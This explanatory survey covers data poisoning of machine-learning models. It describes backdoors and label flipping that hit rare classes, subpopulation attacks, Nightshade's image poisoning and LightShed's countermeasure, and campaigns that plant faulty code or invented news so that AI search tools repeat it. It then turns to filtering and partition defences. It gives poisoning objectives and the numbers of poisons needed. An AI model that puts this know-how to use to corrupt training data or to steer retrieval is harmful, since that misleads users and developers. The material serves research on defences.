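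The researchers used a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50 and grouped the classes by size. The label-consistent attack in the table, which Turner, Tsipras and Madry proposed in 2019, makes an image's own features harder to use.

| Attack | Labels | Common target class | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | clean | 86.67% | 94.81% | 33.71% |
| Wave pattern | clean | 90.81% | 84.60% | 41.43% |
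| Input-aware trigger | wrong | 93.49% | 92.33% | 93.91% |
| Warped image | wrong | 95.05% | 95.82% | 96.59% |

The researchers poisoned half of the target class in the clean-label attacks, which is 2,500 images in a class of 5,000 but only 50 in a class of 100. Nguyen and colleagues had seen a similar decline on traffic signs when they poisoned a tenth of each class.

The dirty-label attacks do not have this limit, because the attacker can take images from any class and relabel them. The poisons made up 10% of the dataset, whichever class was the target. If the class sizes fall exponentially from 5,000 to 100, the dataset has about 14,000 images, and the attacker adds about 1,400 poisons to a class with as few as 100 correctly labelled images. Pang and colleagues suggest that the model then learns the trigger more easily because the poisons dominate the class.

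A stronger trigger can make up for a shortage of clean-label poisons. In a test on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, one attack used a wave-pattern trigger at double strength and poisoned 80% of the target class. It succeeded 90.10% of the time for rare target classes, compared with 95.54% for common ones. The label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 40.96% for common classes to 4.56% for rare ones.

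Methods that help a model learn rare classes can also help an attacker. When Pang and colleagues added logit adjustment on CIFAR-10, the wave pattern's success rate on rare target classes rose from 41.43% to 72.84%. For common target classes, the same change reduced the input-aware attack's success rate from 93.49% to 74.83%. This may be because the adjustment moves the boundaries in favour of rare classes, which makes it easier to push an image into a rare class and harder to push one out. But the adjustment did not improve the label-consistent attack on rare classes.

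Imbalance also hurt detectors that examine a finished model instead of its data. Pang and colleagues tested two of them, MNTD and K-ARM, on an equal mix of clean and backdoored models trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 35% to 56%, no better than guessing. A repair method that removes suspicious channels from the network cut the label-consistent attack's success rate from 85.43% to 15.80%, but left the wave-pattern attack at 94.00% while lowering the model's ordinary accuracy by eight percentage points.

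### Forty-eight trucks labelled as cars

If a class is small enough, an attacker can make a model misclassify most of it by changing a few labels, without using a trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested this on MELAUDIS, a set of about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. About 8,100 of the recordings are of cars and only 260 are of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks in the training data as cars and left the recordings unchanged, as a dishonest annotator might. The poisoned model classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before the attack.

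The 48 wrong labels are 0.5% of the whole dataset, the figure that Dahme emphasises. They are also 18% of all 260 trucks and about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

Overall accuracy is a poor alarm for this kind of attack because it is a weighted average. If s_c is the share of the test set that belongs to class c, and a_c is the model's accuracy on that class, then

overall accuracy = Σ_c s_c × a_c

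Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy on one class r from a_r to a_r′ and leaves the others unchanged. Overall accuracy then falls by

s_r × (a_r − a_r′) ≤ s_r

because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%. Losing every truck would therefore cost at most 2.7 percentage points if trucks make up 2.7% of the test set. Dahme defines the bound by the class's share of the training data and describes it as valid for any attack, but it depends on the test set and on the other classes staying unaffected. In a test set with equal numbers of all six vehicles, losing the trucks could cost 16.7 points.

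The reported figures fit this calculation poorly. In a second experiment, the poisoned model classified 94.87% of the test trucks as cars, which matches 37 of 39. If the clean model had recognised nearly all of these trucks, losing 37 should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. It fell by less than 0.2 points, from 87.6% to 87.44%. Perhaps accuracy on other vehicles happened to rise, or perhaps the clean model was already bad at recognising trucks but confused them with something other than cars. A model that classified every vehicle as a car would score about 84%, so 87.6% does not show that the clean model had learned the rare classes well. Dahme also reports a run with 192 relabelled trucks, more than the training set contains.

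Dahme counts every test truck that the poisoned model classifies as a car as a success for the attack, and gives the corresponding rate for the clean model only as "≈0%". *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) proposed a stricter measure for attacks on a whole class. It compares accuracy on that class before and after poisoning, so mistakes that the clean model already made do not count towards the attack's success.

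Zhao and Lao also found that poisons from only one class tend to disturb other classes. To limit this, their attack includes correctly labelled images from the other classes, altered to strengthen those classes' features. An attacker may therefore need to take extra steps to meet the condition that the accuracy bound depends on.

A developer can detect the loss of a whole class by reporting accuracy for each class, or a table of which classes the model confuses. The unweighted average of the class accuracies is also useful, since losing one class out of six lowers it by up to 16.7 points, however rare the class is. All of these checks require test labels from a source that the attacker could not change.

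Small test classes limit what this can reveal. With 39 trucks and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard error of about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 39) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

A drop from 80% to 5% would be obvious, but a drop to 70% could easily be chance. Developers may need to collect extra test examples of rare classes that matter for safety, even if this makes the test set less like everyday traffic.

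Testing each class on clean inputs does not reveal a working backdoor either. Dahme's second experiment added a trigger, a bright square in the spectrogram of each poisoned recording. The model misclassified the same share of trucks as cars with and without the square, so the attack had only the effect of ordinary mislabelling. In the digit experiment, the 18 relabelled images were only about 7% of the 270 images in the small classes, and the backdoor stayed hidden. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a rare class may therefore have to use few enough poisoned examples that the model still classifies clean inputs from that class correctly. The two experiments used very different data, so they do not show how many is too many.

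As a further defence, Dahme proposes combining the hashes of all recordings and labels into one signed value, which the developer checks before training. As with image hashes, the check only detects changes made after the value is computed, so it would miss wrong labels that an annotator had supplied before then.

### Rare groups without a label of their own

Testing each class separately works only when the victims form a class. In a dataset that sorts people by income, older women in a certain job may be a small group within a large class, and the developer may have no separate test for them. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks on such groups. It defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another by some measure. The attacker can choose people who share certain recorded attributes, or cluster the examples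 in a network's feature space and choose one cluster.

An attacker can target one group within the training data by adding examples of it with wrong labels. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't see the training data or the finished model, but has similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. With 126 poisoned examples, their attack caused an error rate of 74% on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, while accuracy on other images stayed close to that of the clean model. The attack needs no trigger, and the errors extend to members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

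A small group might be easy to attack because an attacker needs only a few mislabelled examples to outnumber the correct ones. As a simple model, suppose a classifier gives every member of a group the most common label among that group's training examples. If the group has ten examples, all with the same correct label, an attacker can change the prediction by adding 11 examples with the wrong label or by relabelling six existing ones. A group of 1,000 would require 1,001 additions or 501 changes.

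Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, proved a result for classifiers of this kind. If a group makes up a share γ of n training examples, an attacker who can change 2γn labels succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−9γn/5)

The group's expected size is γn, so this budget is larger than the simple example requires. It is enough even if chance makes the group up to about four times that size. For a group with ten expected members, the attack would fail in fewer than one in 60 million datasets.

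An attacker who wants as many errors as possible may do better to target large groups than small ones. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that relabels just over half of a cluster, starting with the smallest clusters because they take the fewest changed labels to take over. But relabelling 51 examples in a cluster of 100 produces up to 100 errors, or nearly two per changed label, while relabelling six in a cluster of ten produces up to ten, or about 1.7 per changed label.

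Real models also don't treat each group separately. In tests on simple models, a group's size alone did not predict whether it was vulnerable. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, trained linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a single flat boundary. They attacked more than 12,000 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in Adult, a dataset of US census records labelled by income. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of poisons that would make the model misclassify at least half of its members. The attacker could choose both the features and labels of the poisons.

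Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it correlated strongly with the number of poisons needed. In one artificial dataset, two groups were about equally large and equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but one needed half as many poisons as the other. Across groups in that dataset, the number of poisons needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the size of the training set.

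A better predictor was how much the rest of the data resists the change. Rose and colleagues measured this by

L(θ_target; D) − L(θ_clean; D)

where D is the clean training data, θ_clean is the model trained on it, and θ_target is a model that misclassifies at least half of the group but otherwise fits the data as well as possible. L is the loss. If the difference is small, the boundary can move past the group without disturbing many other examples. If the group lies among others that the model must classify correctly, the attacker has to overcome their influence as well.

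This finding may not fully apply to large neural networks, which can fit small groups more independently than a flat boundary can. In 1,626 experiments with images and text, Gupta and colleagues found that models with more parameters were more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks. They suggest that large models memorise rare groups, which is often necessary to classify those groups correctly but also makes the models easier to poison. When a model treats groups more separately, the amount of poisoned data an attack needs should depend more on the number of honest examples in the group, as in the simple classifier.

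Jagielski and colleagues tested several general defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, and found that each had limitations against these attacks. A developer could test the model on groups as well as classes, but there may be too many groups to check. Rose and colleagues found 4,338 groups by combining up to three attributes in the Adult dataset. To help decide which groups to check first, a developer with trusted data could relabel one group, retrain the model, and use the loss difference to measure how much worse it fits the original data. It would be worth building a separate test set for any group that the model can get wrong while fitting the rest of the data almost as well.

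## Artists and activists who poison scraped data

An image generator trains on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but any one word appears in only a small share of the captions. A few people can therefore influence what the generator draws for that word. Researchers at the University of Chicago used this idea to build a tool for artists who object to developers taking their work from the web without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tool alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns to draw the wrong thing.

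### Few pictures of any one thing

Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million images. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. A generator also learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy", so the researchers counted again, including words with related meanings.

| Word | Share of images | Share including related words |
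|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

These are small shares of a very large dataset. *Nightshade* puts the number of pictures for one concept in the thousands in its abstract, but 0.04% of LAION-Aesthetic is 240,000 images. With related words included, "alien" has about 72,000 pictures and "neon" has about 5.6 million.

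### Altering a picture under a correct caption

The simplest attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs, so that the model draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on a million captioned images. It drew the wrong thing 77% of the time with 500 mismatched pairs for a concept, and 92% of the time with 1,000. However, an automatic check similar to LAION's CLIP filter, which measures how well pictures match their captions, caught 89% of the mismatched pairs.

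Nightshade leaves the caption correct. It takes a real photograph x of a dog and a generated picture a of a cat, and looks for a small change δ to the photograph that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α × max(d(δ) − p, 0)

F gives the features that an open image generator computes for a picture, and d estimates how noticeable the change is to a person. The second term is zero as long as the change stays within the limit p, and α sets the penalty for going over it.

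The first term is the same as in feature collision, but a classifier trained on feature-collision poisons gets one other picture wrong, while a generator trained on Nightshade images links the word in the caption to the wrong features. A request for a dog then produces a cat.

Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues made their poisons more consistent by choosing captions that centre on the word "dog" and generating typical cat pictures from one plain prompt.

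### What 100 poisons changed

The researchers tested the attack on 91 objects and 30 art styles in four image generators. They trained one from scratch and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new images each. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each poisoned concept and counted the attack as successful whenever CLIP classified a picture as something else. With unpoisoned models, this happened less than 8% of the time.

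About 50 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate of 70–80%. Even the pictures that CLIP accepted were often unusable, such as one of a dog with six legs. Participants in a user study rated only 20% of these pictures usable when the model had trained on 50 poisoned samples.

The damage also spread to words with similar meanings. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL, with distances measured between the vectors the model computes for words.

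| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of words | 100 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A developer therefore can't repair the model by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests. Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, but not those in the style of Van Gogh.

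An artist doesn't know which model will train on a picture. An attack using 200 poisoned samples made with one generator succeeded 72–90% of the time against a different generator, compared with 87–96% against the same one. Earlier clean-label attacks on classifiers rarely worked against an unknown network, although they had to make the network misclassify one particular image.

So few poisons are enough because the update is small. If a word appears in 0.04% of captions, an update of 100,000 images contains only about 40 clean pictures for it, so 100 poisons outnumber them. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisons needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of related concepts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,400 poisons for "alien" in a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, and about 110,000 for "neon". These are rough extrapolations from a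 much smaller model, but they suggest that more clean data does protect a common concept. The backdoor that needed only 250 documents didn't have to compete with clean text in this way.

Ben Zhao, Nightshade's lead developer, told Axios (2023), in *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images*, that fewer than a few hundred images could severely damage a new version of a model. In the Nightshade experiments, that many images damaged one concept and those related to it. To noticeably degrade images of unrelated things, the researchers had to poison 250 concepts with 100 images each. They combined these 25,000 poisoned images with 100,000 clean ones, so a fifth of the data was poisoned.

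Later training on clean images removed the effect only slowly. A model poisoned with 500 images still generated the wrong thing 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

### LightShed

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade. Filtering out the images with the highest training loss caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. That left 159 of 300 poisoned images, more than enough for the attack to work. Checking whether images matched their captions also caught 47%. Replacing the captions with automatically generated ones barely helped, because the captioning model usually recognised an altered image of a dog as a dog.

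These filters looked for signs of poisoning in general. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) instead learns what Nightshade's alterations look like from examples, which anyone can produce by running the tool. It can then recognise an altered picture, estimate the alteration and remove it. In the test, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and the researchers report that it also works on other protection tools.

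At that detection rate, one poisoned image in 5,000 gets through, so artists would need to get half a million into the collection for 100 to survive. A new version of Nightshade might evade LightShed for a while, but its users would again be giving developers examples to learn from.

Shan and colleagues had already answered part of this objection in *Nightshade*. They argued that artists get what they want if a developer detects the altered pictures and leaves them out. They also pointed out that a filter has to process millions or billions of images. The first argument fails if the developer removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway, though the developer would then find it hard to claim not to know that the artist objected.

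According to LightShed's project page, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, the Chicago team's earlier tool for protecting an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times by 2025. Some of LightShed's developers work at the University of Cambridge, which says the team publicised the weakness so that artists would know about it. The developers share the code only for research and say they want to help develop stronger protection.

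### Faulty code for crawlers

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has a broader aim than protecting particular pictures. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's makers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity on their website and say they want to "inflict damage" on such systems. An unnamed source told *The Register* that members of the project work for large US AI companies.

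The project gives site owners links to hide in their pages. Readers would not notice the links, but a crawler can follow them to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Its creators hope that a language model trained on this code will write worse code.

How much of this text reaches a model depends on the developer's curation filters, and these varied widely in Zhang and colleagues' tests of deliberately faulty text. Code with a logic error can look normal and still run, so a filter that checks form might miss it. Running the code against tests would catch more errors, but many snippets on the web have no tests.

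Even if the code gets into the training data, all the working code there may weaken its effect. Landymore notes that it was unclear how many site owners would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the material.

### A false report in a search summary

Another campaign, the Reddit group r/poisonai, invents news stories for AI systems to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group, which it calls r/poison, began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In one of the group's invented stories, President Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him.

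Later that month, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary stating that Trump had died of rabies. The summary may have repeated a false statement from a web page, which is a simpler explanation than a poisoned model. A search tool of this kind fetches web pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can repeat false statements from those pages without any change to its training data or parameters.

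The timing supports this explanation. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the error on 25 June. For training to be the cause, a developer would have had to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it within about three weeks. DuckDuckGo used other companies' models, and several that Dellinger lists, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, came out in 2025, before the Reddit group existed.

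Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) points out that a fake news site had also published the story. The site had taken it from the Reddit group, but the search tool may have treated the article as independent confirmation.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers a 2026 Cornell University study of AI agents that research questions on the web. In an interview about the study, 404 Media quoted its finding that 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently make agents produce spam or scams. The study describes the agents as "poisoned", but the attack works through the pages they retrieve, not through training.

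A search company can stop using a bad page as soon as it finds it, and AdNews found that DuckDuckGo's error appeared to have been corrected by August. But removing the page does not remove a false claim that a model has already learned in training.

One kind of attack can still lead to the other, because a crawler may later collect the same Reddit posts for training, along with articles that repeat them. Deduplication may keep several retellings of the same story.

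### Evidence from models in public use

There is no good public evidence that Nightshade, Poison Fountain or r/poisonai has changed the parameters of a deployed model. Shan and colleagues poisoned models they had trained or updated themselves. Download figures show how many people obtained Nightshade, but not how many altered pictures reached a training set or passed its filters. The DuckDuckGo error is evidence about retrieval rather than training.

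This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data and a generator might draw a concept badly for many reasons besides poisoning.

A better test would be to invent a distinctive story, publish it, and later question new models about it with web search turned off. If a model repeated details it could not have guessed, it would have learned them in training. Comparing it with a version trained before the story appeared would make the result more convincing. The secret responses that Bouaziz and colleagues designed for dataset owners work on the same principle. Neither test would show that a campaign had made a model worse overall, which is Poison Fountain's goal.

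### Consent, cost and harm to others

Artists can ask developers not to use their work by joining opt-out lists or adding instructions for crawlers to their websites. Shan and colleagues argue that these measures give artists little power, because developers can ignore the requests and artists have no reliable way to find out. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) describes how site owners also lose traffic and revenue when AI tools use their content without sending readers back.

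Zhao compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. Some critics have compared it to a cyberattack. The team responded, as quoted by DailyAI, that the goal is "not to break models" but to make unlicensed training expensive enough that developers pay for licences. Whether this works depends on how the cost of finding and cleaning altered pictures compares with the cost of a licence. LightShed lowers the cost of finding and cleaning them, which weakens the economic case for Nightshade, though not necessarily the moral one.

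The hot-sauce comparison fits Nightshade better than it fits the other campaigns, because artists alter only their own pictures and can give clean copies to anyone who pays for a licence. But a poisoned generator also harms users who did not take the pictures, and the damage can spread to styles that other artists work in. Poison Fountain aims to damage AI systems in general, including those of developers who would respect an opt-out. The invented news on r/poisonai misled people who were only using a search engine.

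TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" from such campaigns. Reddit took no action against r/poisonai and told AdNews that the group was "clearly satire". A user who reads only a search summary may miss the joke that readers of the group's posts can see. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group's methods work much like those companies use to promote their brands in AI answers. Tolerating these methods as protest may therefore make it harder to object when sellers use them.

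In *AI poisoning*, Marcin Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning scraped data is a useful form of protest. He gives the example of Google's AI Overviews describing an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Such tricks easily expose the limits of AI systems, but he finds it hard to see them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

Poisoning campaigns could harm open research more than the companies they target. A large company can pay for filtering or license its data more easily than a university group or volunteer project that relies on public collections. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Tori Noble defended crawling because journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on it, but accepted that AI crawlers can overload websites. Faulty pages served to every crawler would also end up in archives and research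 datasets, though Noble did not discuss poisoning.

Site owners could reduce this harm by placing poisoned material only on pages they instruct crawlers to avoid. Crawlers that follow those instructions would then never collect it. This doesn't work as well for pictures, because other people can repost an altered image on a site that allows crawling, and a researcher who respects every opt-out may still download it there.

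## Cleaning from verified examples and training on separate partitions

A developer who finds a poisoned picture in a training set may not know whether an artist, a dishonest supplier or the buyer of an expired domain put it there. Two kinds of defence work without knowing the source. A filter looks for poisons and removes them before training. A partition defence leaves the poisons in but trains many models on separate parts of the data, so each poison can influence only one model.

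### Comparing each image with 22 verified ones

SAGE, a filter Han and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a few images that an expert has checked. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the expert's set held 22 images from the suspect training data: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Similar filters usually rely on 100 to 1,000 verified clean images, and one relies on 10,000.

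The developer first trains a network on a different dataset, so that pictures of the same class get similar feature vectors. This network then stays fixed. For each image i in the suspect data, SAGE computes

score(i) = Σ_j g_j exp(τ × sim(i, j)) / Σ_j exp(τ × sim(i, j))

The sums run over the verified images. The similarity sim(i, j) is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes image i if its score is at least 0.5.

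Suppose an image is equally similar to both verified poisons, and equally similar to all 20 clean images. The clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, so the score reaches 0.5 only if

exp(τ × gap) ≥ 10

where the gap is how much more similar the image is to the poisons. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one test of their network and 3.5 in another, which would require a gap of at least 0.18 or 0.65. If the expert finds no poisons at all, every score is 0 and SAGE removes nothing.

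The researchers tried seven clean-label attacks, three without a trigger and four with one. The table shows results for two of the attacks without a trigger, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and pixel changes of at most 16 out of 255. EPIC drops images whose training gradients are unlike those of other images. Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they seem, and here it dropped the 1,000 ranked lowest.

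| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye polytope | none | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Bullseye polytope | SAGE | 496 | 336 | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | EPIC | 481 | 8,756 | 15% |
| Bullseye polytope | Meta-Sift | 84 | 916 | 35% |
| Gradient matching | none | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Gradient matching | SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% |
| Gradient matching | EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% |
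| Gradient matching | Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 | 40% |

Across all three attacks and three pixel limits on CIFAR-10, SAGE removed at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and discarded between 272 and 505 clean images, at most about 1% of the clean data. After this cleaning, no attack succeeded in more than one of 20 trials.

Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points when the developer retrained only the last layer, and by about five points when training started from scratch. As with Deep k-NN in the same test, the lost images probably do not explain most of the larger drop. All five filters lowered accuracy by between 3.7 and 7.0 points in that test.

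Backdoors were harder to remove. When the attacker poisoned a tenth of the target class, SAGE reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91.2% to 13.1%, but the three attacks that put a simple trigger on unusual examples still succeeded between 27.2% and 46.2% of the time. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but this is a change from six successful trials to two.

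### Who verifies the examples

Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons with correct labels and altered features. Ordinary visual checks are therefore unlikely to supply two confirmed poisons, and the researchers expect these to come from slower forensic work, for example after an incident. In their CIFAR-10 tests, an expert who recognised every poison would still have to check about 200 random images to find two, or about 3,800 if the attacker had used only 25 poisons.

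The expert can also make mistakes, but the researchers did not test this. In the example above with a τ of 13, suppose one of the 20 "clean" images is a poison that resembles the confirmed ones. The gap needed to remove an image then rises from 0.18 to 0.23. With two such mistakes, the score can never reach 0.5, because equal numbers of similar poisons are then labeled clean and poisoned.

Each class needs its own verified clean images. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images, compared with about 200 in the same test when they picked two per class. If the expert has verified no frog images, a clean frog image may resemble a poisoned ship image more than it resembles any verified image.

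Random picks would work even worse on imbalanced data. If a dataset has 14,000 images and the smallest class has 100, there is an 87% chance that 20 random images include none from that class. Choosing two from every class solves this, but two images may not represent a varied class well, and they may not be clean. If a quarter of a class of 100 is poisoned, there is a 44% chance that two random images from it include at least one poisoned image. RPP also depends on a clean sample that represents the small classes. The SAGE tests used only classes of equal size, so its performance on rare classes is unknown.

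### Filters for captions and conversations

*TraceGuard*, from September 2026, describes a filter that cleans image-text data without verified examples. The filter relies on the idea that a small group of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they probably have something in common.

The filter uses public CLIP encoders to find the ten pairs whose images are most similar to a given image. It then measures how well the captions agree:

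support(i) = (1/10) Σ_j cos(caption i, caption j)

A fox picture with the caption "cat" has low support, because its neighbours are fox pictures with captions about foxes. Careful attackers avoid such mismatches, so TraceGuard also looks for phrases that recur in many captions or whose removal would make a caption fit its neighbours better. It combines six measures into five rankings and looks for pairs in the top tenth of several rankings. Finally, it may replace this group with all pairs that share a suspicious phrase, or with a smaller group that stands out sharply.

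Across 19 attack setups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. After training on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the setups. However, removing most of the poisons did not always stop an attack. In one attack, the filter removed 91% of them, but the success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing every poison reduced the success rate to 1.55%.

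The results also depend on how much of the data is poisoned. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. An outsider would rarely control 5% of a large web collection, even by buying expired domains.

TraceGuard also removed examples from unpoisoned data, discarding 5–10% of datasets from a single source and 20% of a mixture of sources. One reason may be that when no group stands out clearly, the filter starts from the smallest fraction on its list instead of removing nothing. Rare but legitimate examples can also get extreme values, so the filter may remove them disproportionately.

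Filters were even less effective on the question-and-answer pairs that users contribute for fine-tuning. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who wants the fine-tuned model to reveal other contributors' questions. Each poisoned example pairs a request for a question about some topic with an ordinary question on that topic. With 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean mathematics examples, one model reproduced 8.44% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38% without poisoning.

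The researchers ran each of three detectors of unusual text on the requests, on the answers and on both together. They also used a language model to check whether each pair was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. Five of the nine detector settings found no poisons. The best overall result came from a detector run only on the answers, which caught 38.8% of the poisons, though 63% of its alarms were false. The language model caught 4.1%. A request for a mathematics question followed by a mathematics question can pass all three of its checks.

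### A vote among models trained on separate parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not require finding the poisoned examples. The developer splits the training data into k parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions on each input by vote. A hash of each example alone determines its part, so adding or removing one example changes only one part.

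This leads to a guarantee. Suppose class A wins with n_A votes and class B comes second with n_B. In the worst case, one poison changes one model's vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After r such changes, A still wins if

n_A − r > n_B + r

or if the two are equal and the rule for ties favours A. The prediction therefore withstands any

r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋

additions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. The value of t is 0 if ties go to A and 1 if they go to B.

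If 50 models vote 35 to 15, changing ten votes produces a tie. The prediction withstands ten added or removed examples if the leading class wins ties, and nine otherwise. Altering an example can change two votes, because it removes the original from one part of the data and may add the altered version to another. The vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand only five altered images, or four if the leading class loses ties. This matters because most clean-label attacks alter existing images. A developer of a web dataset could assign each image to a part by its web address, so that a replaced image would stay in the same part and affect only one vote.

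The guarantee holds regardless of what the poisons look like or how they are labeled. It also covers backdoors if the developer counts the votes on the input with the trigger in place. The table gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still classified correctly with a guarantee.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
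|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger gap in the vote, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes. On digits, which are easy to learn, the method tolerates hundreds of poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, it loses a lot of accuracy to guarantee protection against nine added images or four altered ones. Several clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 used 20 to 50 altered images, so the guarantee would not cover them.

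Levine and Feizi also describe a version that defends against attackers who can only change labels. Each model learns features from all the images without labels, then uses only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.02% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels. Its guarantee holds only if the images are trustworthy, so it does not cover clean-label attacks.

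### Classes with fewer examples than parts

A class with m examples can appear in at most m parts. If m is smaller than the number of parts, some models are trained on no examples of the class and cannot vote for it.

Take a dataset with 20 lynx pictures and split it into 50 parts. The chance that a given part gets no lynx is

(49/50)^20 ≈ 67%

so about 33 models have never seen one. The other 17 have mostly seen a single picture. Even if all 17 recognise a lynx, the vote might be 33 to 17 for "deer". The formula then guarantees that seven or eight poisons cannot change the answer, but the answer is wrong. The guarantee only means that a prediction stays the same.

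A class can also have more examples than there are parts and still have too few in each part. If 100 lynx pictures are split among 50 parts, each part has two on average, which is very little to learn from. The traffic-sign data has about 900 images per class on average. When Levine and Feizi split it into 100 parts instead of 50, each model had about nine images per class instead of 18, and the accuracy of the vote fell from 89.20% to 55.90%.

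The usual remedies for small classes conflict with the guarantee. A developer could distribute the lynx pictures evenly among the parts, but adding one picture might shift many others into different parts. Copying every lynx picture into all 50 parts would give each model enough examples, but one poisoned picture would end up in every model's training data.

### Cost at scale and later improvements

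Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as the number of parts grew. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took the 16 models 78 seconds and the large model 14, because each small model had to process every image.

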